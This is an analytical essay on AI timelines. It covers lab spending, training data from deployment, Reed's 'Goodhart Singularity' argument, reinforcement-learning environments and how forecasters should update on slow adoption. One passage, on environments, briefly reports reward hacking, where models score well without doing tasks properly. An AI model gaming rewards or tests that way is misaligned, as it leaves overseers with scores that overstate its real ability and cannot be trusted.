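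Anthropic's amended filing of early November showed about $895 billion in spending commitments, nearly all for future computing power. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver in full, which is more than Anthropic's current sales run rate of $81 billion. Goldman Sachs does not expect the company to take in more cash than it spends in any full year before 2030. Unless sales grow much more, investors will have to cover the difference.

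Investors have been willing to provide funding so far. Anthropic's public offering and a private sale of shares raised $107.3 billion in November. The private buyers included Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Microsoft, which sell Anthropic chips or computing power. A supplier that invests in its own customer can help that customer keep buying chips for a while, even if end users buy less than expected.

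The large technology firms have less spare cash than they used to. A Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), shows that the four largest spenders had $144 billion left after investment in the first nine months of 2025. In the same months of 2026, they invested $496.7 billion of the $498 billion in cash their businesses generated. They now need outside money as well. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and Meta $95 billion. The four lost about $900 billion of market value in one day after their October results, although Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses were growing quickly.

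Investors' patience depends on the revenue they expect. In early October, prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion later that month, after the company briefed them on its finances and soon after growth had slowed in the third quarter. A further cut in November may have had less to do with the adoption of agents, because it followed a general fall in technology shares.

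Investors care about expected uptake, which can stay high while current uptake is low. According to Zvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to rivals if this fails. An investor who believes in that plan might pay for years of research before accountants or travel agents use the results, because they expect a great many customers eventually. Investors can therefore keep up the pace of research for some years despite low adoption, but they are unlikely to do so indefinitely, because each year of slow uptake makes the expected sales harder to believe in.

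### What a funding shortfall would do

The filing that disclosed Anthropic's $81 billion revenue run rate also warns that growth may slow sharply, Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has to keep paying for its chips, even though its customers can leave at any time. It would therefore still owe those payments if growth in agent sales stalled at the end of 2026.

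Those fixed contracts would protect research at first. Anthropic can't normally cancel its largest agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The cash it held in June and the money it raised in November total about $239 billion, though part of that may have gone to existing shareholders who sold stock in the offering. The five largest contracts cost $103 billion a year, so this money would pay for them for about two years even without any customers, ignoring wages and other costs. Anthropic also uses the same pool of chips for all its work, so losing customers would free some chips for experiments.

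Cuts could come sooner to the chips Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI, because in 2027 Anthropic will gain the right to end that contract on 90 days' notice. The chips will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. OpenAI might have to cut faster or slower than Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell which because they can't see its contracts in the same detail.

A forecast for 2028 would therefore change only a little, because laboratories have already ordered many of the chips that will be running by then, but a forecast for 2035 would change much more. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If it grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the figures used for the core loop imply a gain of about 17 ECI points a year. If computing power instead grew only 1.5-fold a year from the start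 of 2028, while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the gain would fall to just under 10 points a year. A model otherwise due at the end of 2028 would then arrive about nine months late, and one due at the end of 2035 would arrive nearly six years late.

The delays would be longer if algorithms also improved more slowly, which is likely when researchers have fewer chips for experiments, but shorter if AI had made research self-sustaining before the money ran out. The shortfall would therefore have little effect on the forecast of someone who is confident that research will be automated by 2028. A forecaster who gives that an even chance would mainly push back the dates for cases where laboratories miss 2028 and still need more chips every year.

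## What AI systems learn from being used in the world

Customers also supply laboratories with records of how agents perform in real jobs. When an accountant corrects an agent's monthly accounts, the session contains a problem the laboratory did not have to invent, the agent's attempt at it and an expert's correction. An auditor may later find out whether the corrected accounts were right. If the laboratory trains on many such records, its next accounting agent should be better, so more accountants will use it and produce more records.

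Adoption doesn't always strengthen both this data loop and the loop through customers' money. A bank that forbids training on its files provides revenue but no data, and people using a free agent can provide data without paying. Cunningham and colleagues include both loops in their longer condition for self-sustaining acceleration, but they found very few estimates of what laboratories spend on data, so outsiders can't yet say how strong the data loop is.

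### The argument of *The Goodhart Singularity*

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may automate AI research. He denies that AI better than people in every field would quickly follow, for these reasons:

1. It is impossible to get good at most things without practice.
2. Laboratories lack the data their models would need to practise most things.
3. Learning more from each example won't solve this, because for most tasks the relevant data doesn't exist.
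4. Simulations and artificial data won't solve it either.
5. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. Reed's title refers to AI systems in an isolated data centre that keep raising their own test scores without becoming more capable outside the data centre.

He bases the first premise on how uneven models' abilities are. A model can outscore law graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to work as a lawyer. We would expect this unevenness if models get good at whatever they have practised, and the large differences between a single model's scores in tax and legal work fit that explanation.

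The second and third premises rest on the difference between doing a job and describing it. Programmers have put their code on the internet, but people who negotiate contracts or raise money have mostly published advice. Reed compares learning from such advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He thinks even a model that learned far more from each example would make no progress, because there are no examples of the work itself.

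For much office work, the data that AI laboratories lack already exists in companies' huge archives of contracts, ledgers and emails, and the laboratories just don't have permission to use it. Many people also become useful within weeks of starting a job, even with no record of how that employer does things, because they can learn from a few corrections. An AI system that learned equally well would need only a little experience of the job.

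One of Reed's two reasons for doubting simulation is that a laboratory can't tell whether practice is working unless it can grade the results. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. If a model's score rose from 60% to 80% while the share of its accepted solutions that maintainers would also accept fell from 60% to 45%, its real success rate would stay at 36%.

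His other reason, which he considers more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Some information doesn't exist until people make choices, so no simulation can contain customers' reactions to a product they have never seen. Reed similarly doubts that a future model could design a better military drone without advice from the front line or prototypes that crash. But human engineers need those things too, so Hayek's point shows only that AI would have to run trials as people do, which requires much less than use throughout the economy.

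### Practice that laboratories can buy

Laboratories already buy a lot of practice for their models, much of it in reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, by Barber and Denain, draws on interviews with 18 people at laboratories and the start-ups that supply them. It reports that environments for mathematics and coding came first, but those for office work, where models navigate sales software, file reports and edit spreadsheets, are now growing quickly.

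More than 35 companies sell such environments, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Some copy websites such as DoorDash so that agents can practise ordering food. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Five hundred copies would cost $10 million, which is less than two hours of OpenAI's revenue at its September 2026 run rate. Total spending on environments is much higher. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year.

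Laboratories also pay for records of real work. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* cites a report that OpenAI and a partner, Handshake AI, asked contractors for files from current and past jobs. Contractors had to include the original request to show what the work was for, and OpenAI gave them a tool for removing confidential details. Other specialists write new material. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who says billions of dollars are going to doctors and other experts for questions, example answers and the reasoning behind them.

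The computing needed to train on a task can cost enough to justify paying well for the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives the example of a model attempting each task 64 times per training run. At 500,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) per attempt and $15 per million tokens, the computing for each task costs $480 per run, or $2,400 over five runs. Mechanize sells these tasks, so it has an interest in persuading laboratories to spend more on them. If a laboratory paid $2,400 for each task, $1 billion would buy about 417,000 of them, or more than 400 in each of a thousand occupations.

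That might cover the routine parts of many jobs, but it would miss much of what varies between employers. Barber and Denain's interviewees named reward hacking, in which a model scores well in an environment without doing the task properly, as a leading concern. The interviewees also found it hard to produce more environments without lowering quality. AI could help build them, and Cunningham and colleagues consider this kind of training data a plausible target for automation. Reed would reply that an AI system can't reliably grade work it doesn't yet understand.

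AI systems may learn much of what they lack from a few willing users. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work and later ones to learn less, perhaps following a power law. Suppose every tenfold increase in consultants removes 20% of the remaining types of mistake. The first thousand would remove 49% of the original types, and the next 999,000 would remove only another 25%. If learning works like this, a laboratory would gain more from a thousand users in each of many occupations than from a million in one.

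Most of these substitutes require access to jobs but not broad adoption. A laboratory could pay a few hundred accounting firms to test its agents while the rest of the profession ignored them. Reed mentions that a laboratory could also build factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. He argues that the expense and the laboratory's involvement in the economy would still limit the pace of progress. He may be right, but his conclusion could then hold even if no outside firm ever used an agent.

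A fixed sample of jobs could become less useful over time. Reed credits the researcher Herbie Bradley with suggesting that AI may change the mix of tasks in the economy as it spreads. For instance, once agents prepare routine tax returns, accountants may spend their time on disputes that few firms used to have. A laboratory that had trained its models on earlier accounting jobs would have few examples of these disputes, so it would need new records from firms that already used agents.

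### Whether practice carries over to new work

If skills learned in one environment carry over to many others, laboratories can buy a modest number of environments and expect wide improvement. Otherwise, each new kind of work needs its own environment, and the slow progress Reed describes becomes more likely. He cites an account by Mechanize in which an engineer spends a week building an environment to fix one failure in a leading model. Reed had seen no compelling evidence that the results of this method generalise, despite more than a year of heavy investment in it. Patel pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the question, and Reed thought Amodei relied on weak analogies to an older form of training, in which models learned from large amounts of internet text.

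The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% of freelance projects in less than a year, across very different kinds of work. Training in some fields may have helped in others, or laboratories may have paid for training in many of the fields the index covers. Public test scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Someone would have to train a model on several occupations, then compare its progress in an occupation left out of that training with the progress of a model that had no such training. A laboratory could do this, but outsiders would need to know what was in its training data.

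Even broad improvement might fall well short of the "superintelligence" in Reed's argument. Interconnects describes language models as becoming more robust where they already work and succeeding in a few new areas at a time. It reports no sign of anything like AlphaGo, the Go program that reinforcement learning made far stronger than any person. It also calls data research the foundation of algorithmic progress. If that is right, an automated laboratory that ran out of useful data would find fewer algorithmic improvements too.

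### An intelligence explosion through deployment

Patel expects use in the world to matter most once AI can learn on the job. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), he describes a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies of an AI system do different jobs throughout the economy, learn from them as people do, and pool what they learn. People can't copy skills directly from one mind to another, but one AI system could in effect learn every job this way. Patel thinks such a system might rapidly become superintelligent without any further improvement in its algorithms.

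In his later essay he adds a mechanism suggested by Millidge. It resembles the periodic retraining that Kokotajlo expects inside laboratories, except that the lessons would come from specialised agents working throughout the economy. If 10,000 copies each work for a month, together they accumulate over 800 years of experience, though much of it would be repetitive.

This loop should favour whichever laboratory has the most useful agents, because that laboratory would collect the most experience. Patel seems to have become more worried about that. In December 2025 he expected rivals to copy each advance quickly, as they had before, and did not expect a runaway advantage for the first laboratory to make progress on learning at work. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), he predicts that the returns to being ahead will accelerate. Firms would also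 find it harder to change suppliers, because they would be replacing an agent that knew their business with one that didn't.

If agents learned mainly from their work, keeping the best model in-house would have a disadvantage that it doesn't have in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 and pulls further ahead. Anthropic used Claude Mythos in-house from February 2026 and released it publicly in June. In that case, Patel argues, a competitor with a slightly worse model could use those four months to catch up. He expects laboratories to subsidise customers who allow training on their sessions, and perhaps to deny their best models to firms that refuse.

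All of this depends on a form of learning that doesn't yet work well. Patel expects an early, flawed version before human-level learning, which he thinks could take 5 to 10 years from late 2025. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever agrees that the lack of such learning is a major obstacle, while Amodei has been more hopeful. Zvi replies that today's models could transform the economy even without it, because people would reorganise work around what the models can do. In that case wide use would do so without an intelligence explosion.

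In Patel's scenario, uptake that is slow today could speed up once agents can learn. An agent that could learn might spread in months through a company where one that couldn't might spend years in a few departments. The large gains from deployment would begin only after the breakthrough that made this learning possible, and automated researchers could make that breakthrough.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

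The core feedback loop needs only the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the broad capabilities used for economically valuable work in general are a by-product of the loop. Progress in these broad capabilities depends on how much each algorithmic improvement helps with ordinary work.

We can call that last quantity the pass-through. It is the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithms become 1% more efficient. Let *g* be the percentage change in the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency after a 1% improvement in algorithms, and let *s* be the percentage change in the pass-through after the same improvement. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for accelerating broad capabilities then reduces to

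*g* + *s* > 0

If *g* is 0.2, algorithmic progress is speeding up by itself. Broad capabilities speed up too if the pass-through is constant or falls by less than 0.2% for each 1% improvement in algorithms. If it falls faster than that, progress in ordinary work slows down even as algorithmic progress keeps speeding up.

The table illustrates this with made-up rates of progress. Algorithmic efficiency triples in the first year, and its logarithmic growth rate doubles each year. Both kinds of capability start with the elasticity of 6.5 from the earlier calculation, and the gains are in points on a scale like the ECI's.

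| Year | Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Narrow gain | Broad gain if pass-through halves each year | Broad gain if pass-through falls by two thirds each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 times | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 81 times | 29 | 7 | 3 |

A shortage of practice data is one reason the pass-through might fall. A laboratory can generate endless problems in code optimisation and check the answers, but better algorithms may soon have learned most of what they can from its limited records of office work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They also acknowledge that separating the two so cleanly is a strong simplification, since a narrow acceleration would probably include mathematics and much ordinary programming, which also have economic value.

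Forecasters might struggle to notice a falling pass-through, because the benchmarks behind the ECI tend to cover work that is easy to score. A laboratory's models could therefore improve faster and faster on the index while their usefulness to an insurer grew at the same rate as before.

### A world of uneven progress

Suppose a laboratory automates most of its algorithm research in 2028, and the pass-through then falls. Its agents propose thousands of ways to speed up training and test most of them within hours. Mathematicians make similarly rapid progress, because computers can check many proofs. Early signs of such a lead are already visible. In January 2026 the newsletter Planned Obsolescence forecast the year's progress in AI, and by early March its estimate for software tasks looked too low. By the middle of the year, AI systems had proved dozens of obscure theorems.

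An insurance company using the same models gets excellent software, but its AI claims agent lacks the rules for which exceptions the company makes for long-standing customers. Those rules are in the memories of three employees and in old emails that the agent has no reason to look for. A smarter model might generate better questions, but it still couldn't learn the answers until somebody used it on real claims and corrected it.

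Delays in a biology laboratory are harder to reduce. Suppose an AI system can design 1,000 candidate proteins in an afternoon, but the laboratory can make and test only 50 a week, so testing them all takes 20 weeks. Making the system a hundred times faster would save less than an afternoon. If the system became better at choosing which proteins to test, the laboratory might find a good one in two weeks instead of 20, but improving those choices much further may require results from experiments that nobody has done yet. More robots and technicians would help, but both require spending outside the AI laboratory.

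The unevenness might end abruptly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system working to improve benchmark scores could discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. A system using them might learn the insurer's exceptions in a week. The biology laboratory would gain less, because its experiments would take as long as before.

Reed doubts that isolated AI researchers could make this discovery. He argues that they couldn't tell good learning methods from bad ones without testing them on a diverse set of real problems, and points out that evolution had such a set. But people can learn spreadsheets and tax law, though neither existed when human learning evolved. A laboratory could test a learning method on newly invented games, unfamiliar programming languages and company archives it had bought. A method that did well on all of these might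 still fail in an accounting firm, but the laboratory could find that out with a small trial.

### How the milestone changes the answer

Broad adoption matters least as a source of data when the milestone is an automated coder or researcher, because a laboratory can train on its own researchers' records. Reed accepts coding as an exception to his argument because Anthropic benefits from being its own customer. A laboratory may still need outside sales to pay for chips, but it doesn't need corrections from users in unrelated fields such as travel to train a research agent.

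Reed's argument matters more for a forecast of when AI will be *able* to do most jobs. To build such AI, laboratories would need practice material from many occupations, though perhaps from only a small sample of employers in each. Adoption is part of what a forecast of transformative AI predicts, because an AI system that could run every factory but ran none would not have had an effect comparable with that of the industrial revolution.

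The uptake that milestone requires depends partly on how far research alone can raise economic output. Erdil and Barnett try to estimate this in an essay for Epoch AI, using growth accounting, which divides past growth among its causes. Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year. About half came from capital deepening, meaning more machines and buildings per worker. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth that more capital and labour don't explain.

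Privately funded research accounted for about 0.2 of the 0.8 percentage points of annual growth in total factor productivity, and Erdil and Barnett estimate a similar amount for public research. The two together account for 0.4 points a year, which is half of the growth in total factor productivity but only about a fifth of the growth in output per hour. Erdil and Barnett attribute the rest of total factor productivity growth to factors such as better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge. They conclude that AI will raise output mainly by doing ordinary work, though they agree that automating research alone could add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

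Critics of the essay object that past shares come from a world in which researchers were scarce. People take decades to become scientists and can do only a few hours of hard thinking a day, whereas a laboratory could copy an AI researcher as often as its chips allowed. The size of this objection depends on elasticities. Erdil and Barnett put the elasticity of output with respect to labour at about 0.6 and think it is around five times the figure for research, which would then be 0.12. On those numbers, a tenfold increase in labour multiplies output by about 4. Research effort would have to grow 100,000-fold to do the same, because

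10^(0.6/0.12) = 10^5

Erdil and Barnett also consider that the data may understate research's contribution to growth, since its benefits spread far beyond the firms that pay for it. They calculate that if research explained all growth in total factor productivity, its elasticity would be about 0.3. A 100-fold increase in research effort would then raise output as much as the tenfold increase in labour. Millions of AI researchers might provide that 100-fold increase, so the accounting doesn't rule out large effects from research alone. However, these elasticities describe small past changes, and nobody knows whether they would hold for increases this large.

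Another objection is that AI research is a special case because of the core feedback loop. Erdil and Barnett reply that a shortage of experiments would probably stall the loop. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. They calculate that if thinking and experiments were no easier to substitute for each other than that, a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. They admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself. Critics add that their essay leaves out a feedback loop in which AI designs better chips, which would ease the shortage of experiments but would also depend on factories.

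Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model the automation of both research and ordinary production. Growth in their model eventually exceeds 5% a year, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and only 19% higher by 2060. The gains are slow because of what they call weak links. When a product requires many tasks that can't replace one another, the slowest task limits output however fast the others become. They based the pace of automation on history and used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had already taken over. They warn that their numbers are preliminary and will change. Their estimates would be far too low if AI researchers automated tasks much faster than past inventors did.

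Their historical findings also make it harder to separate the effects of research from those of use. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, almost all growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared, even with machines improving at their actual rate. Research was needed to invent the better machines, but most of the gain came from using them for more tasks.

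Some milestones don't depend on economic output. A cure for a common cancer could be worth far more to people than it added to measured growth. Critics of Erdil and Barnett also argue that a country could gain a decisive military advantage by automating research on weapons, chips and cyberattacks. A government and a few suppliers would need to use the technology for this, but most firms would not.

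## How far slow adoption should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster has estimated the chance that laboratories will soon have an automated researcher, and then learns that agents are spreading slowly through ordinary firms. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, the effect of this news depends on the likelihood ratio:

P(slow uptake, if an automated researcher is coming) / P(slow uptake, if it is not)

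The forecaster multiplies the odds of an automated researcher by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 almost rules out an automated researcher.

### An example with invented numbers

All the probabilities in this example are invented. A forecaster gives a 30% chance that some laboratory will have an automated researcher by the end of 2028. If one is coming, the forecaster gives slow uptake in 2026 a probability of 0.6. Old software and legal liability could hold firms back even then, and two years leave a lot of time for agents to improve. If no automated researcher is coming, slow uptake has a probability of 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, and the new forecast is

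(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.18/0.81 ≈ 22%

The forecast falls by only 8 percentage points, partly because the forecaster already expected slow uptake, giving it an overall probability of 0.81. The original 30% must equal the average of the forecasts after slow and rapid uptake, weighted by the probability of each. So even if rapid uptake would have made an automated researcher certain, slow uptake could not have lowered the forecast below about 14%.

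The hypothetical 30% is close to a real forecast. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 a little below 30%, up from about 15%. He also came to expect much better short-term performance on very large programming tasks that are easy to check. Moving from 15% to 30% takes a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, so slow adoption with a ratio of 0.67 would undo roughly half of that change. But Greenblatt warns that his guesses shift when he reconsiders them, so an adjustment of one or two points would be too small to distinguish from those shifts.

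### When direct measurements make uptake redundant

A limp is evidence of a broken ankle, but a doctor who has a clear X-ray learns little more from the limp. Statisticians say that the X-ray "screens off" the limp. In the same way, direct measurements of agents' research abilities screen off uptake if

P(automated researcher, given measurements and uptake) = P(automated researcher, given measurements)

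Relevant measurements include how often agents finish real research tasks unaided and how well they do when they have to design their own experiments. A forecaster who knows these learns little more about automated research from slow adoption, which then mostly reflects things like prices, regulation and old software.

Suppose that 30% is now the forecast *after* taking the measurements into account. Slow uptake might then have a probability of 0.80 if an automated researcher is coming and 0.85 if not. These numbers are invented too. The forecast becomes

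(0.3 × 0.80) / (0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.85) = 0.24/0.835 ≈ 29%

A forecaster can count the same weakness twice if it both limits agents' research and slows their adoption. Someone who lowers a forecast because research agents trust bad results, then lowers it again because accountants reject agents' unchecked work, may be reacting to the same problem both times.

Test results rarely make adoption data completely redundant as evidence of what agents can do. Thousands of firms try agents on work that nobody designed as a test, and they may discover failures that no benchmark covers. Even if test results did make the data redundant, adoption would still affect laboratories' budgets.

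### How far to trust the laboratories' own figures

The most relevant measurements come from the AI companies themselves, which choose what to count and publish. The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly measure how much their staff use agents, not how much faster research has become. A company selling shares benefits from appearing close to automated research, but Chan and colleagues warn that companies might also understate automation to avoid government intervention.

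Official thresholds are less informative than detailed figures, because a model just short of a threshold would get the same label as one far below it. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research as "not reached", according to FutureSearch (2026), which publishes forecasts. FutureSearch put the chance of a reported crossing before the end of 2027 at about 31%. It gave a 43% chance on a separate question about a research-automation milestone, largely because it was unclear whether a laboratory's announcement met the definition.

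A forecaster who only half trusts the laboratories' figures should give uptake more weight than one who trusts them fully. Suppose the figures are equally likely to be informative or worthless. The probabilities are 0.80 and 0.85 if they are informative, and 0.60 and 0.90 if they are worthless. These average to 0.70 and 0.875, so slow uptake lowers a 30% forecast to about 26%.

If laboratories stopped publishing figures altogether, outside evidence would matter even more. But adoption can show only what released models can do. If a laboratory kept its best research agent in-house, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, customers' experience would be out-of-date as well as indirect evidence of its progress. A lack of published figures is therefore a reason to be less certain, but only a weak reason to expect a later date.

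### Which kinds of uptake reveal the most

Slow uptake is better evidence when the work resembles AI research and there are few other explanations for the delay. The table ranks four kinds of uptake by these two criteria. The probabilities are again invented and assume the forecaster starts at 30% and has no direct measurements.

| What is slow | Probability if an automated researcher is coming | Probability if not | Forecast afterwards |
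|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended use by software and machine-learning teams outside the laboratories | 0.30 | 0.70 | 16% |
| Long tasks in firms with few obstacles | 0.50 | 0.80 | 21% |
| Ordinary office use | 0.75 | 0.90 | 26% |
| Consumer shopping agents | 0.90 | 0.95 | 29% |

Machine-learning teams outside the laboratories write code and run experiments similar to those inside, and they can buy the released models. They also face few of the obstacles that delay adoption at banks and hospitals. If they still had to supervise every step, the most likely explanation would be that the agents were not good enough, though cost or the laboratories' access to better models could also explain it. The amount of supervision matters because a team that corrects its agent every ten minutes supplies much of the judgment itself. Most adoption surveys don't record how often people intervene.

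The next case is long tasks in firms with few obstacles. A small online business with modern software and little legal risk has less reason than a hospital to keep agents out. If its agents can't keep a project going for a week, they might also struggle with a long series of experiments.

Some experiments deliberately remove the obstacles to adoption. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes agents that run simulated vending machines, a group of agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Because these managers already have the job, employers' reluctance to use AI can't explain their failures. The review lists the gap between tidy and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting, but these experiments are still small and unusual ways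 to measure it.

Slow adoption in ordinary office work is weaker evidence about timelines for automated AI research because many other things affect it. Slow adoption of shopping agents is almost no evidence, since people may enjoy choosing what they buy or distrust software with their credit cards.

Multiplying the four likelihood ratios together would be a mistake because the four kinds of uptake share causes. For instance, all four could be slow because agents are expensive or the public distrusts them, and the forecaster would then be counting one fact several times. Multiplying the ratios would lower the forecast from 30% to about 8%.

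### Why rapid uptake would not settle the matter

In the first invented example, rapid uptake has a probability of 0.4 if an automated researcher is coming and 0.1 if not. Seeing rapid uptake would raise the forecast from 30% to 63%. This large increase depends on the assumption that agents would rarely spread quickly unless automated research was near.

The assumption is doubtful because agents could become common in offices while remaining poor researchers. A price cut could increase uptake without any change in ability, and a software company could add agents to a program millions of people already use. If rapid uptake has a 30% probability even when no automated researcher is coming, observing it would raise the forecast only to 36%.

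The same correction also makes slow uptake weaker evidence. If rapid uptake has a probability of 0.3 without an automated researcher, slow uptake has a probability of 0.7, and seeing it lowers the forecast only to 27%. A forecaster who would barely change their forecast after rapid uptake of office agents therefore can't treat slow uptake as strong evidence.

Rapid adoption by programmers would be stronger evidence than rapid adoption by shoppers, but mainly about when an automated *coder* will arrive. Firms can buy agents that write and test code well even if those agents give up good research ideas too soon. After such a boom, a forecaster could reasonably move the forecast for an automated coder much earlier and the forecast for an automated researcher only slightly earlier.

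### What moved Kokotajlo and Lifland

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, explains why two forecasters came to expect an automated coder sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The median is the date by which a forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of being reached. They count it as reached when a laboratory would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

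The reasons Kokotajlo and Lifland listed were about measured ability. They switched to a newer version of METR's time-horizon measurements and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he lowered that to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by a little over six months.

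The two forecasters mentioned uptake as further support. Claude Code's annualised revenue was over $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its release. Programmers, the customers whose work is closest to the milestone, had adopted it rapidly. Neither forecaster cited the spread of agents through offices or households.

They also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who still expected automated research sooner than they did. They reasoned that if nobody at these companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in its favour. By the same logic, if rapid uptake in the invented examples would move a forecast one way, slow uptake must move it at least slightly the other way.

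Adoption does not seem to explain the remaining gap between the two men's forecasts either. According to the AI Futures Project, the biggest difference is probably in their intuitions about how soon current progress in coding agents will lead to an automated coder.

### Three anchors, one of them a measure of adoption

On 16 August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a further update, in which Brendan Halstead joined Kokotajlo and Lifland. It added two ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. Until then the group had relied on METR's time horizon, which has two large weaknesses for this purpose. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and forecasters disagree about how much the trend will speed up.

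The method that the AI Futures Project now weights most heavily uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a laboratory's software engineers. The group assumes that the *gain*, meaning uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. If *U* is today's uplift, *V* is the uplift an automated coder would provide and *D* is the doubling time of the gain, the wait is

*D* × log₂((*V* − 1)/(*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the gain (uplift minus 1). The gain would take 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which points to May 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.5, the gain would be half as large, and the date would be one doubling, or five months, later. If the doubling time were ten months, the date would be early 2030. The estimate therefore depends more on how fast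 uplift is growing than on its current level.

The growth rate is the input that relies most on self-reports. Surveys of Anthropic's employees gave an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, about seven months later, 4 with Claude Mythos Preview. The gain above 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled roughly every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

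The surveys also measured different things. The 1.25 is a median among staff selected for their heavy use of Claude Code, while the 4 is a geometric mean from the later survey. Employees probably also exaggerate their gains. This wouldn't affect the doubling time if they always exaggerated by the same proportion, but if greater enthusiasm led them to exaggerate more in the later survey, uplift would appear to be growing faster than it was.

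Revenue is the only one of the three anchors that measures adoption. The group related the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to its models' ECI scores, extended the relationship, and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first got an automated coder. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, but the group expected growth to slow and used a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

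Slow adoption would affect this forecast only through the revenue anchor, unless it also affected the other two anchors. For example, if revenue had a fifth of the weight and disappointing sales moved its date back by two years, the weighted average of the three dates would be about five months later.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had applied each method. The same forecasters chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they could have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. They mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing inputs, though Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

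Another check in the same update suggests how far public reaction can lag behind research. Overall progress had run at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, but the group's biggest error was in predicting how important the public would consider AI. The survey it had chosen showed no progress. Even so, the three authors slightly shortened their timelines for an automated coder.

### Newman's indicators and Greenblatt's question

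Steve Newman, one of Toner's coauthors, gave adoption a larger role in early 2025, when he listed signs that would distinguish a fast path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a slow one. By AGI he meant AI that could do more than 95% of economic activity cost-effectively, including any new jobs. He thought the most important question was how much AI was speeding up AI research, but he doubted that outsiders could see the answer, so he chose indicators that the public could observe.

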